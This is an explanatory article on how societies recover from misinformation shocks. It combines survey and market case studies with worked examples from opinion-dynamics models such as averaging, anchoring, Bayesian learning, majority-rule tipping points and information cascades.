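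Johnson and colleagues conclude that beliefs in false claims are hard to change, but their measure of belief complicates this conclusion. They asked only people who had heard the claim that week whether they believed it, and they counted "not sure if it's true or untrue" as belief. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people hear a claim one week and 10 of them accept it, and that three months later 20 people hear it and 5 accept it. Measured belief is 25% both times, even though half as many people heard and accepted the claim the second time. The second measurement also leaves out the 80 people who didn't hear the claim that week, any number of whom might still believe it.

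The researchers showed everyone accurate information after each question, so belief should have fallen faster in this panel than in the city as a whole, which makes the lack of change more striking. But new members joined throughout the year, and they had seen few of these corrections. Also, if a fifth of the panel had heard a claim, only about 40 people would have answered the belief question, too few to detect a modest change.

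For *COVID-19 Misinformation Trends in Australia* (2021), Pickles, Cvejic and colleagues surveyed people in April, May and June 2020, during the first lockdown. New cases fell drastically over these weeks, but agreement that the threat of COVID-19 "is greatly exaggerated" barely changed, averaging 1.99, 2.07 and 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement that the government's restrictions were stronger than needed was also stable, at 2.14, 2.16 and 2.19. Only agreement that the authorities were covering up the benefits of herd immunity declined, from 2.52 in April to 2.39 in May, and the June survey did not ask about it.

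This is weak evidence that people fail to recover from a shock. The claims were already circulating before the first survey, so the surveys have no baseline, and most participants rejected the claims from the start, which left little room for improvement. Whether restrictions are too strong is also partly a matter of opinion. By June only 43% of those invited to continue were still answering, and three quarters of them had a university education.

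In its polls on four false vaccine claims, KFF has consistently found that at least half of adults answer "probably true" or "probably false", and that fewer than one in ten answer "definitely true". The share who said it was definitely false that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA rose from 24% in April 2025 to 31% in a later KFF poll. Many of the people who changed their answer had probably been unsure before, since so few had thought the claim was definitely true.

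### Why belief in election fraud persisted

In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied the persistent false belief that election fraud is widespread in the United States. They used six surveys between August 2020 and January 2023, a period that includes Trump's false claim that fraud had cost him the 2020 election. Participants estimated how common six kinds of fraud were, such as voting more than once, and the researchers counted an answer of "thousands" of cases or more as belief in widespread fraud. After the election, this belief became less common among Biden supporters and more common among Trump supporters, among whom it had declined only slightly by 2022. For five of the six kinds of fraud, at least 85% of people stayed on the same side of the "thousands" threshold from one later survey to the next.

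The size of the original shift is uncertain. Trump supporters were already more likely to believe in most kinds of fraud before the election, and Trump had been making such claims since 2016. The survey question also changed, from US elections in general in August 2020 to the 2020 presidential election in later surveys. Trump repeated the claim during and after the election, so this was partly a case of steady exposure.

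To find out why the belief lasted, Lavigne and colleagues recorded the web browsing of about 1,600 of their participants around the 2020 election and 1,500 around the 2022 midterms, with their consent. A language model identified the articles about election fraud and classified more than 80% of them as questioning the claim that fraud was widespread. But few people read much of this coverage. In 2020, only 55% of Biden supporters and 44% of Trump supporters opened any article about election fraud, and only 9% and 4% opened a fact-check. In 2022, the shares who opened any article about election fraud fell to 29% and 26%.

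A short calculation shows how much this inattention matters. In an experiment by the same researchers, reading a fact-check lowered belief in false fraud claims by an average of 0.20 points on a four-point scale, and it also worked among Trump supporters. The effect on a whole group is roughly

change in average belief = effect on each reader × share of the group reached.

If a fact-check lowers each reader's belief by 0.20 points and 4% of Trump supporters read it, average belief among Trump supporters falls by 0.008 points, even before the effect fades. Ordinary articles that questioned the claims reached 42% of them, which would lower average belief by 0.084 points if those articles worked as well as a fact-check. So a correction can work on almost everyone who reads it and still barely change collective belief if few people read it.

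Lavigne and colleagues also found that people tended to read what suited their own side, a pattern called selective exposure. In the week after reading an article that questioned the fraud claims, Trump supporters also read one that left the claims unquestioned 34% of the time in 2020, compared with 17% for Biden supporters. Reading the second article could undo the correction, as climate-sceptical opinion articles did in an experiment by Nyhan, Porter and Wood. Still, 70% of Trump supporters who read anything about fraud read more articles that questioned the claims than articles that did not.

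Inattention better explains why corrections failed to reach people than why people believed the fraud claims in the first place. Many people who read nothing about fraud online still thought it was widespread, so they must have formed the belief in other ways, such as from television, social media posts or friends, none of which the browsing data included. Among people who denied that Biden was the rightful winner, 41% had seen an article questioning the fraud claims, compared with 48% of those who accepted the result. This seven-point gap can't account for much of the difference in belief, and some of it probably arises because people who already believe a claim avoid articles that question it. Lavigne and colleagues acknowledge that their browsing data can't establish what caused the beliefs.

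### What separates fast recoveries from slow ones

| False claim | What researchers or reporters measured | Largest shift | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions at the White House, 2013 | Dow Jones index | −1% | complete within 10 minutes of the tweet |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | S&P 500 index | nearly +6% | over 90% of the gain gone within about 30 minutes |
| United Airlines bankruptcy, 2008 | share price | −76% | about 85% on the first day, the rest in a week |
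| Tylenol and autism, 2025 | emergency room orders | −20% | returning to normal after about 10 weeks |
| Four health claims, St. Louis, 2021–22 | belief among people who had just heard the claim | unknown | no significant change in a year |
| Widespread election fraud, 2020–23 | survey answers of Trump supporters | uncertain | slight after two years |

The false market reports were easy to check. Reporters could ask the White House about a tariff pause, and people in Washington could see whether the White House was on fire. A voter can't personally check whether thousands of people voted twice, and a parent can't check the long-term safety of a vaccine, so both have to decide whom to trust. But United's shares took a week to recover fully from a false report of its bankruptcy, which was also easy to check.

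People also face very different consequences when they are wrong. An investor who sold on the hacked tweet lost money within minutes, but one person's belief about election fraud almost never harms that person. Patients and doctors deciding about Tylenol were in between. They had a reason to care about the truth, but avoiding the drug seemed an easy precaution, which may be why orders took weeks rather than minutes to return to normal.

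Denials worked fastest when they came from a source believers already trusted on the subject. The Associated Press denied a tweet from its own account, and the White House denied a report about its own policy. In the Tylenol and election cases, the president made the claim, so the denials came from doctors, journalists and officials whom many of his supporters trusted less. In KFF's poll, 56% of Republicans said the Tylenol claim was definitely or probably true, a far higher share than among Democrats.

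Political identity is also involved, because accepting that the 2020 election was fair means Trump supporters have to accept that their side lost. Fact-checks lowered false belief among Trump supporters too, so identity doesn't stop people from responding to evidence. It may slow recovery mainly by influencing what people read and whom they trust.

We can't tell from these cases which difference matters most, because the quick recoveries had nearly all the advantages at once. The false market reports also ended within minutes, while people kept hearing the claims about vaccines and fraud for months or years. Some of the contrast also comes from measuring different things, since market recovery is measured by prices rather than by asking people what they believe.

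### Do false claims create beliefs or find believers?

Researchers disagree about how much false claims change what people think. Some argue that the claims mostly reach people already inclined to believe them. Lavigne and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Budak and colleagues, which found that few people see untrustworthy content online and that those who do tend to have extreme views. Lavigne and colleagues' own browsing data show a similar concentration, with 1% of participants in 2020 accounting for 39% of all views of articles that did not question the fraud claims. If those readers would have believed in fraud anyway, the articles made little difference to public opinion.

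Randomised experiments show that false claims have some effect on their own. In experiments by Coppock and colleagues, a single exposure raised false belief slightly, and Lavigne and colleagues cite experiments in which politicians' claims of fraud lowered trust in elections. The Tylenol case gives similar evidence outside the laboratory, though about behaviour rather than belief. Orders fell from the day after the announcement, and only for pregnant patients, the subject of the warning. Existing attitudes to medicine can't easily explain that pattern.

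Researchers disagree partly because they study different kinds of claim. Few people visit unreliable websites, but three quarters of American adults heard the president's claim about Tylenol. The inclination to believe may also come partly from earlier false claims. Trump supporters were more likely to believe in fraud in August 2020, but by then they had been hearing claims of fraud from Trump for almost four years. In a study that begins in 2020, any effect of those earlier claims would look like a pre-existing attitude.

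In the St. Louis panel, the odds of having heard that the vaccine was more dangerous than the virus were 3.4 times as high for Black members as for white members. Black members were also more likely to believe or be unsure about three of the four claims. Johnson and colleagues point both to mistrust of medicine after past abuses and to a history of harmful health information aimed at African Americans. Mistrust would make people more inclined to accept a false claim, and such a history would expose them to more false claims, but the survey can't separate the two effects.

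How much recovery to expect after a shock depends on how many of the people who believe the false claim would have believed it anyway. If most would have, even a perfect correction of the shock's effect would leave most of the false belief in place.

### Answers given out of loyalty

Some people tell interviewers that they believe a claim in order to support their side, which researchers call expressive responding. A person who says "the election was stolen" to show loyalty to Trump has no reason to change that answer when new evidence appears, so the survey curve would stay flat even if private belief had recovered. The stability of individual answers in the election surveys doesn't show that the beliefs were sincere, because people answering out of loyalty would also repeat their answers.

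Lavigne and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Graham and Yair, describe the fraud beliefs as largely sincere. The payment experiments by Stein and colleagues support this, since bonuses for correct answers removed only a fifth to a third of the gap between the parties. If the same held for a 30-point gap on election fraud, 6 to 10 points would be insincere. The true figure could be higher, because a bonus of about a dollar may not persuade a committed supporter to give the other side's answer. It could also be lower, because people may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct to get the money, while believing the opposite.

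## What sets the speed of return in mathematical models

It is rarely clear from real events why one group recovered faster than another, because the likely causes occur together. A mathematical model lets researchers change one cause at a time. In the models below, people revise a belief in rounds, and a shock pushes some of those beliefs away from the truth. The models differ mainly in what pulls the beliefs back. A round is one exchange of views, which might take an hour or a month, so the models can be used to compare recovery times but not to estimate them in days.

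### Averaging other people's opinions

In the simplest model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot set out in 1974, people repeatedly average their own opinion with the opinions of others:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is how strongly person i believes the truth in round t, from 0 to 1, and w_ij is the weight person i gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ana and Ben each believe with strength 0.70 that the town's water is safe. Ana gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9 and Ben's 0.1. Ben gives his own opinion a weight of 0.6 and Ana's 0.4. A false report reaches only Ben and lowers his belief to 0.20.

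| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Ben recovers most of his old belief, but he pulls Ana down, and they settle 0.10 below where they started. The size of this permanent shift depends on influence, which counts how much weight a person's opinion ends up with after it has passed through everyone else. The influences v_i add up to 1 and satisfy v_j = Σ_i v_i w_ij, which gives Ana 0.8 and Ben 0.2. The general rule is

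permanent shift = Σ_i v_i × (shift in person i's belief).

For Ben, that is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The result is the same in a large group if the people whom the shock moved by 0.5 together hold 20% of the influence. The group never recovers because each round of averaging leaves the influence-weighted average unchanged, and the equation has no term for whether the water is safe.

A poll gives everyone equal weight, so it can show a recovery or decline produced by influence alone. When the report reaches Ben, the simple average of his and Ana's beliefs falls from 0.70 to 0.45 and then climbs to 0.60. If the report had reached Ana instead, the average would also have fallen to 0.45, but then kept falling to 0.30 long after the exposure had ended.

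Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied large groups whose members start with independent, noisy information and then average their beliefs. They proved that such groups converge to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero as the group grows. They also found that reaching the truth does not depend on how fast the group reaches agreement, so a group can agree quickly and still be wrong.

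*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (2009) adds "forceful" people, who sway others more than others sway them. If the forceful people sometimes learn from someone else, the group still reaches a consensus, but it can be far from the one it would have reached without forceful people. The worst outcomes occur when several forceful people listen only to those who probably got their information from the forceful people themselves. Real networks also change over time. Mudekereza (2025), in *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks*, found that random changes in who talks to whom help sparse networks reach the truth, but can slow learning and cause lasting disagreement in well-connected ones.

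The same lack of recovery appears in models where people choose between two options instead of holding a degree of belief. In the voter model, a randomly chosen person copies the opinion of another. Filho and Crokidakis (2026), in *Opinion dynamics under electoral shocks in competitive campaigns*, simulated this model with 1,000 voters, 10% of whom initially supported candidate A. They then added a brief shock in which supporters of the rival switched to A with probability 0.3. Average support for A rose during the shock and stayed at its new level afterwards. A shock lasting two time steps gave A a majority on average.

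Although the average stays flat, each simulated electorate eventually becomes unanimous, and the chance that it settles on A equals A's share when the shock ends. Filho and Crokidakis also gave voters a memory, which made them less likely to adopt an opinion they had rarely held before. Long memories dampened or delayed the effect of shocks.

Repeated shocks can delay or hasten unanimity in the voter model. Argany Herrera, Alvarez-Zuzek and Artime (2026), in *Opinion dynamics under large-scale exogenous events*, studied shocks that occur at random and return the group to its original split. When opinion started out evenly divided, the shocks greatly delayed unanimity. When more than about 81% of people started on one side, occasional shocks brought unanimity sooner, because they cut short the runs in which opinion had drifted back towards an even split. In this model, the group can become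 unanimous on either the true or the false side.

### A pull towards an earlier view

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added an anchor to the averaging model. In each round, people also move part of the way back towards a fixed earlier view:

x_i(t+1) = λ u_i + (1 − λ) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here u_i is person i's earlier view and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the anchor. Suppose the group has settled down and a shock then moves everyone's belief by an amount d. The anchors don't move, so each round keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of the shift:

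shift after t rounds = d × (1 − λ)^t

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − λ)

The half-life is 1.9 rounds when λ = 0.3 and 13.5 rounds when λ = 0.05. It grows without limit as λ approaches zero, where the model reduces to the averaging model. The half-life doesn't depend on d, so a large shock loses half its effect as quickly as a small one.

Nordio and colleagues model a very large group as a continuous fluid of opinions, with an anchor of the same kind, whose strength, α, they call stubbornness. They simulated breaking news that gave almost everyone the same extreme belief. With α = 0.1, the group returned to its usual spread of opinion in about a tenth of the time it took with α = 0.01. This is because two people in conversation move towards each other by equal amounts, which leaves the average belief unchanged, so only the anchors can shift it. The average returns at rate α, with a half-life of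 ln 2 / α, which is about 7 time units for α = 0.1 and 69 for α = 0.01.

In this model, stubborn people recover faster because stubbornness means attachment to the view a person held before the news. The effects of true news therefore fade as quickly as those of false news. This attachment can also explain belief regression. The effects of fact-checks in the 2020 election experiments had a half-life of about 12 days, which corresponds to λ = 0.056 if a round lasts one day. We can't tell from the model whether a false claim that nobody corrects would fade at the same rate.

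The anchor need not be true, so a group that was mostly wrong before the shock goes back to being mostly wrong. A long campaign might also change the anchors themselves. Once beliefs settle, the group's influence-weighted average belief equals the influence-weighted average of its anchors. If people with 20% of the influence have had their anchors moved by 0.5, the group's average stays shifted by 0.10, as it would in pure averaging. Years of repeated claims about election fraud may have moved anchors in this way, which would explain why opinion among Trump supporters barely changed after 2020.

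### Accumulating evidence

Neither averaging nor anchoring includes a truth signal. Modellers usually add one with Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person changes a belief in response to evidence. The rule is simplest when beliefs are written as odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true gives it odds of 3:1. Evidence that is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies those odds by 1.5.

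Suppose a resident gives odds of 3:1 that the water is safe. A convincing false report is worth 27:1 against safety, so the odds fall to 3:27, or 1:9. Each week, a water test adds evidence worth 1.5:1 for safety.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the water is safe (%) | 10 | 14 | 20 | 27 | 36 | 46 | 56 | 65 | 74 | 81 |

The resident is back above the original 75% after nine rounds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a simple formula:

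rounds needed = ln(strength of the shock) / ln(strength of the evidence per round) = ln 27 / ln 1.5 = 8.1, rounded up to 9.

Unlike an anchored belief, which recovers fastest just after the shock, this belief recovers slowly at first. It gains only 4 points in the first round and 10 in the sixth, because a person who is nearly certain of something false hardly responds to one mild piece of contrary evidence. A researcher who measured this belief for only two rounds would think that recovery had stalled.

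The resident hasn't fully caught up after nine rounds, either. Without the false report, the same nine tests would have raised the odds to 115:1, or a belief of 99%. The shock leaves the odds 27 times lower than they would have been, and this factor never shrinks. Its effect on belief does become negligible, though. After 20 rounds, belief is 99.7% with the shock and 99.99% without it.

In a real group, few people read the water tests, and the rest learn from those who do. Ali Jadbabaie, Pooya Molavi and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi modelled this as non-Bayesian social learning. In their model, people apply Bayes' rule to their own evidence, then average the result with their neighbours' beliefs. The model is non-Bayesian because people don't try to work out what evidence their neighbours had. As long as everyone is connected, directly or through others, the group can learn the truth even if no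 member could alone.

The speed is easiest to calculate if people average the logarithms of their odds. The group's influence-weighted log-odds then rise in each round by

learning rate = Σ_i v_i × ln(strength of person i's evidence per round).

If the people who read the tests hold 10% of the influence and everyone else sees no evidence, the learning rate falls from 0.405 to 0.041, and recovery from a 27:1 shock to the whole group takes 82 rounds instead of nine. If the readers hold half of the influence, recovery takes 17 rounds. Jadbabaie, Molavi and Tahbaz-Salehi derived a rate of learning from the same two factors, the quality of people's evidence and their influence. When some people simply have better evidence than others, learning is fastest if the best informed are also the most influential. Papers that extend the model include *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian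 Learning* (2015) and *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026).

People may also discount evidence they dislike. *Opinion dynamics model based on cognitive biases* (Sobkowicz, 2017) models this with a filter that evidence passes through before people update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. The filter can favour information that matches a person's existing belief (confirmation bias) or the views of their political group. Even when everyone received the same objective evidence, the simulated people either agreed on the truth or stayed divided, depending on how strong the filter was.

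A moderate bias only delays recovery, but a strong one can prevent it, as the formula for the resident shows. If a filter weakens each test from 1.5:1 to 1.1:1, recovery takes 35 rounds. If it weakens each test to 1:1, the tests no longer change the resident's belief, which never recovers.

### Majorities and tipping points

In the models discussed so far, a larger shock lengthens recovery or leaves a larger residual. Other models have two stable states, one in which the group accepts the truth and one in which it accepts the false claim, with a threshold between them. A shock that pushes the group past the threshold suddenly changes the outcome, because the group then continues towards the false claim without any further shock.

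In *Modeling Rumors* (2002), the physicist Galam used a mathematical model to explain a French rumour that no plane had hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. A book promoting the claim sold more than 200,000 copies within days. In the model, people meet in small groups at lunches and coffee breaks, and everyone leaves with the view that the majority held at the start. An evenly split group adopts whichever view fits a preconception common in the country. Galam assumed that the French preconception was scepticism towards the United States, so evenly split groups in France adopted the rumour.

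Let P be the share of people who accept the truth, and suppose that a third of meetings have two people, a third have three and a third have four. The truth wins a pair only if both people hold it, which has probability P². It wins a group of three if at least two hold it, with probability 3P² − 2P³, and a group of four if at least three do, with probability 4P³ − 3P⁴. Averaging the three gives the share after one round of meetings:

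P(t+1) = (4P² + 2P³ − 3P⁴) / 3

This share stays the same only at 0, at 1 and at 0.847. If more than 84.7% of people start out accepting the truth, the rumour dies. If fewer do, the truth dies, even when it begins with a large majority. Galam calculated what happens when 80% accept the truth at first:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
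| Share accepting the truth (%) | 80 | 78 | 77 | 73 | 69 | 63 | 54 | 41 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The truth is at a disadvantage only because tied groups adopt the false belief. If ties went to the truth instead, as Galam supposed they would in England, the truth would need only 15.3% support to win. The threshold also depends on the mix of group sizes. When ties go to the false belief and there are equal numbers of pairs and groups of three, the truth's threshold is 100%, so even one person who doubts the truth would eventually convert everybody. With 30% pairs and 70% groups of three, it is 71%.

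Recovery also slows down near the threshold. In a group that unanimously accepts the truth, a shock that converts 5% of people takes 6 rounds to shrink below 1%, a 10% shock takes 11, and a 14% shock takes 17. A 16% shock never fades. Close to the threshold, halving the distance between the shock and the threshold adds about three rounds.

Galam didn't fit the model to surveys, and took the 20% of early believers as given. It is also unrealistic for everyone to change their mind at every meeting. Galam acknowledged that some people never do, which would make the takeover incomplete. A bigger problem is that the model predicts a stable state of false belief in France, but according to Galam the rumour was soon almost forgotten, after newspaper editors had jointly denounced it. The model leaves out such interventions and any evidence that could favour the truth, so it shows only what conversation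 could do on its own.

### When imitation outweighs evidence

A group can stay misinformed even under a constant truth signal. *Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field* (Niu, 2026) represents each opinion as an arrow that can point towards the facts, away from them, or anywhere in between. The facts, the person's original opinion, and the opinions of neighbours all turn the arrow. An opinion counts as misinformation if it points more away from the facts than towards them.

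Niu simulated 12 people, setting the pull of the facts at 1 and the pull of the original opinion at 0.75. Eight started out misinformed, and all eight corrected themselves when nobody imitated anyone else. When Niu placed the same people in a ring, where each imitated two neighbours with a strength of 3, two stayed misinformed permanently. In another simulation, Niu spread the original opinions evenly around the full range of directions. Nobody stayed misinformed without imitation, but a quarter did at an imitation strength of 2, and half did at 32.

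People in the ring get trapped because their opinions are close to those of their neighbours, even when people on opposite sides of the ring disagree completely. Anyone who turned towards the facts would have to break with both neighbours. Niu proved that the best overall compromise between the three forces always has everyone on the factual side, and that a group that starts entirely on that side stays there. The ring gets stuck because its members can't reach that compromise through small steps that each reduce the tension.

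In the model, a shock therefore seems able to cause a trap only if it pushes some people past the halfway point, and how many it pushes matters. Niu found lasting errors at some settings where isolated people would have corrected themselves when each person had a 50% chance of starting out misinformed, but none at any of these settings when the chance was 10%. The trap may also result partly from how the model simplifies opinions. Real opinions can differ in many ways at once, and if the arrows can move in a third dimension, a small disturbance can break up the stuck pattern.

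*Peer influence breaks ergodicity in an opinion dynamics model with external information* (2025) finds a similar trap when people choose between two opinions. Strong peer influence breaks ergodicity, meaning that the long-run outcome depends on where the group started. The group can therefore stay wrong even while the outside signal continues.

### When a shock damages trust

A shock may also harm a group's ability to correct itself. Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, treats trust as a shared resource, like a fishery that overfishing can deplete. Trust T runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

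dT/dt = r G (1 − T) − h M T

where G and M are the average attention that people give to credible information and to misinformation, r is the strength of repair and h the strength of harm. When trust falls, people find credible information harder to process and turn to misinformation, which lowers trust further.

Malhotra tested the model by adding a temporary surge of misinformation. Trust fell, attention moved towards misinformation, and the group ended up in a lower-trust state. Malhotra describes this as consistent with lock-in.

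The equations suggest a more complicated explanation. Let q be people's average taste for misinformation, from 0 to 1. If everyone experiences the same level of trust, Malhotra's rules for attention make G almost equal to (1 − q)T and M almost equal to q(1 − T). Substituting these gives

dT/dt = T(1 − T) × [r(1 − q) − hq].

Trust rises or falls depending on the sign of the bracket, which doesn't contain T. So if trust was already rising, a surge that lowers it without changing people's tastes should eventually wear off, however far trust falls. Trust rises when the average taste for misinformation, q, is below r/(r + h), and falls when q is above it. With r = 1.5 and h = 2, which are among the values that Malhotra used for a neutral group, this threshold is 0.43, so a surge that raised q from 0.40 to 0.46 would turn a recovery into a collapse. Nothing in the model would pull tastes back,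 because they spread by imitation, much like opinions in the averaging model.

The low-trust ending could therefore mean that the surge changed people's tastes, or that trust was still recovering slowly when the simulation stopped. Malhotra didn't calibrate the model to data and presents it as a way of comparing mechanisms. Still, the model suggests that rebuilding trust may not be enough after a shock if people have also acquired a taste for unreliable sources.

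### Competing claims and rebounds

A false claim can also seem to die out and then return without new exposure from outside. *Competing Social Contagions with Opinion Dependent Infectivity* (Sampson and Restrepo, 2025) models two rival beliefs that spread like diseases. At any moment, a person is spreading one of the beliefs or neither. Everyone also has a leaning towards one side, scored from −1 to +1. Each time someone hears a claim, their leaning moves towards it, as in the illusory truth effect. People are quicker to adopt a claim they lean towards and slower to drop it, which is confirmation bias.

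Whether a claim spreads depends on its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each spreader recruits before losing interest:

R = r₀ × (1 + X + ε) / (1 − X + ε)

Here X is the group's average leaning towards the claim, r₀ is the reproduction number in a neutral group (one with no leaning), and a larger ε means a weaker bias. The claim grows if R is above 1. With r₀ = 0.66, as in one of Sampson and Restrepo's examples, and ε = 0.1, the claim shrinks in a neutral group but grows once the average leaning passes 0.23.

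A rebound happens when the leaning crosses this threshold while the number of spreaders is still falling. We can calculate when this happens for a false claim with no rival in a group that starts out neutral, using the speed at which exposure changes leanings in the same example (K = 0.4):

| Share of the group that the shock turns into spreaders | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 10% | The claim dies out, but the average leaning stays at about 0.13 |
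| 20% | Spreaders fall to about 4% of the group, then rise to 93% |

The dividing line is at about 13.5%. The number of posts falls at first after both shocks, so someone tracking posts might conclude that the group had recovered from each. Even the smaller shock does lasting damage. After it has died out, a second shock needs to recruit only about 3% of the group to take over, because the group's leaning is already more than halfway to the threshold.

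These results depend on the assumption that a leaning never fades while nobody is spreading the claim. If leanings drifted back to an anchor, a long enough gap between the shocks would remove the danger. The evidence on individuals is thin but doesn't rule out the assumption. In experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues, belief in uncorrected false headlines didn't decline over a month. Sampson and Restrepo looked for data that could confirm or refute the rebound in real networks and found none good enough.

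In Sampson and Restrepo's model, a group that leans slightly towards the truth can also end up believing the false claim if both beliefs spread easily and enough people spread the false one at the start. A strong initial leaning towards the truth prevents this, which they take as an argument for warning people in advance. They also simulated steady recruitment to the false claim, as a network of automated accounts might produce. The truth could still prevail, but a small share of the group kept spreading the false claim for as long as the recruitment lasted.

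### How recovery time grows with the size of the shock

| Model | Effect of a larger shock | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | No recovery at any size, and a larger residual | Twice the shock leaves twice the residual |
| Anchor, λ = 0.3 | Each doubling adds one half-life | To come within 1 point of the old belief takes 10 rounds after a 30-point shock and 12 after a 60-point shock |
| Evidence worth 1.5:1 a round | Time grows with the logarithm of the shock's strength | 9 rounds for a shock of 27:1, 17 for one of 729:1 |
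| Majority rule with ties going to the rumour | Time grows faster and faster up to the threshold, then there is no recovery | 6 rounds for 5 points, 11 for 10, 17 for 14, never for 16 |
| Competing claims with bias | The claim dies out below the threshold and rebounds above it | 10% of the group fades, 20% takes over |

One recovery curve is often not enough to tell these models apart. A belief that returns to its old level in ten rounds could be anchored, responding to evidence, or just short of a threshold. The shape of the curve helps somewhat, since an anchored belief recovers fastest at the beginning and a belief that responds to evidence can start slowly. Comparing shocks of different sizes in similar groups would be a better test. A constant half-life would fit the anchor model, while one that lengthens sharply as the shocks grow may mean a threshold is close.

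Researchers have rarely been able to run this test. They can't ethically cause a large rise in false belief across a whole community, and real shocks don't come in measured sizes. The misinformation in the 2020 election experiments raised false belief by about 4 points on average. A shock that small would fade in several of these models, including some in which a shock of 20 points would never fade. How quickly people recover from a small experimental shock is therefore a poor guide to how a society would recover from a large one.

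## How visible popularity changes the speed of correction

A resident who wonders whether the town's water is safe can often see how many neighbours have liked or shared the warning, but not what those neighbours know. Social signals such as likes, shares and download counts affect recovery from a misinformation shock in three ways. They carry information, since people who endorse a claim may have evidence for it. They make people's errors correlated, since someone who follows the crowd repeats its mistakes. They also hide doubt, since a like looks the same whether the person was certain or guessing, and it usually remains after the person has changed their mind.

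### How an information cascade forms

In an information cascade, earlier people's choices give later people good reason to ignore their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a model in which people choose one after another.

In the town example, suppose the water is safe, but residents initially think it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each resident tastes the water and then posts "safe" or "unsafe". The taste points to the right answer 70% of the time. Residents can read earlier posts but don't know how anyone else's water tasted.

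1. Ann's water tastes odd, so she posts "unsafe".
2. Bob can tell from the post that Ann's water tasted odd. If his does too, he posts "unsafe". If his tastes fine, the two observations cancel out and he tosses a coin. Either way, suppose he posts "unsafe".
3. Carol's water tastes fine. Two "unsafe" posts have a probability of 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the water is unsafe and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it is safe, so they favour "unsafe" by about 3:1. Her own taste favours "safe" by only 7:3. Taken together, the evidence makes it 57% likely that the water is unsafe, so she posts "unsafe" too.
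4. Dave knows that Carol would have posted "unsafe" whatever she tasted, so her post tells him nothing. He is in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after him.

A thousand posts could therefore rest on one person's taste and another's taste or coin toss. The probability that a cascade settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

where p is the accuracy of each person's evidence. With p = 0.7, this is 75%. Seeing other people's posts therefore helps a little, since a resident who relied on taste alone would be right 70% of the time. But if residents could see one another's evidence as well as the posts, a large group would almost always reach the truth.

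Cascades also start early. In this example, two matching posts are enough to start one, and the first two posts match 79% of the time. The outcome also depends on the order of the evidence. If two people with odd-tasting water post before two whose water tastes fine, everyone ends up posting "unsafe", and in the reverse order everyone posts "safe".

### Why a little public evidence can break a cascade

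However many people join the cascade, the evidence in their posts favours "unsafe" by only 3:1. Suppose a laboratory publishes a "safe" result from a test that is right 70% of the time, as accurate as one resident's taste. The odds fall to 1.3:1, and the next resident whose water tastes fine will post "safe". Posts become informative again because people are using their own evidence. A "safe" result from a test that is right at least 88% of the time would start a cascade towards the truth. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such cascades fragile and show that even the possibility that the facts have changed can break one, as when residents hear that the town may have replaced a pipe.

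But public evidence can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose the town council announces its opinion before anyone posts, and councils are right 71% of the time. Everyone should then follow the council instead of their own taste, so the group is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if the council had said nothing.

A cascade is also fragile only if people realise how little evidence it contains. A reader who mistakes ten "unsafe" posts for ten independent tastings would put the odds in favour of "unsafe" at nearly 4,800:1. Cancelling that out would take ten laboratory tests with "safe" results, each as reliable as one tasting.

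In laboratory tests of cascades, people tend to copy others too little. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed an experiment in which 20 or 40 people took turns drawing a ball from one of two urns and guessing which urn it was. Each could see the earlier guesses but not the earlier balls. After several identical guesses, the rational choice is to copy them, but participants relied on their own ball so often that a wrong majority could not sustain itself.

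### Popular songs and planted votes

Researchers can rarely tell whether something is popular because it is good or because it was popular earlier. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, separated the two by letting 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the people who saw these counts among eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero.

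In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people who chose independently, and the hits differed between worlds. Both effects were stronger in a repeat of the experiment that listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them across the screen. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If the same holds for false claims, visible popularity mainly brings them more readers. But while anyone can judge a song by listening to it, few people can judge a claim about vaccine safety by reading it, so they may also rely on popularity when deciding whether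 to believe it.

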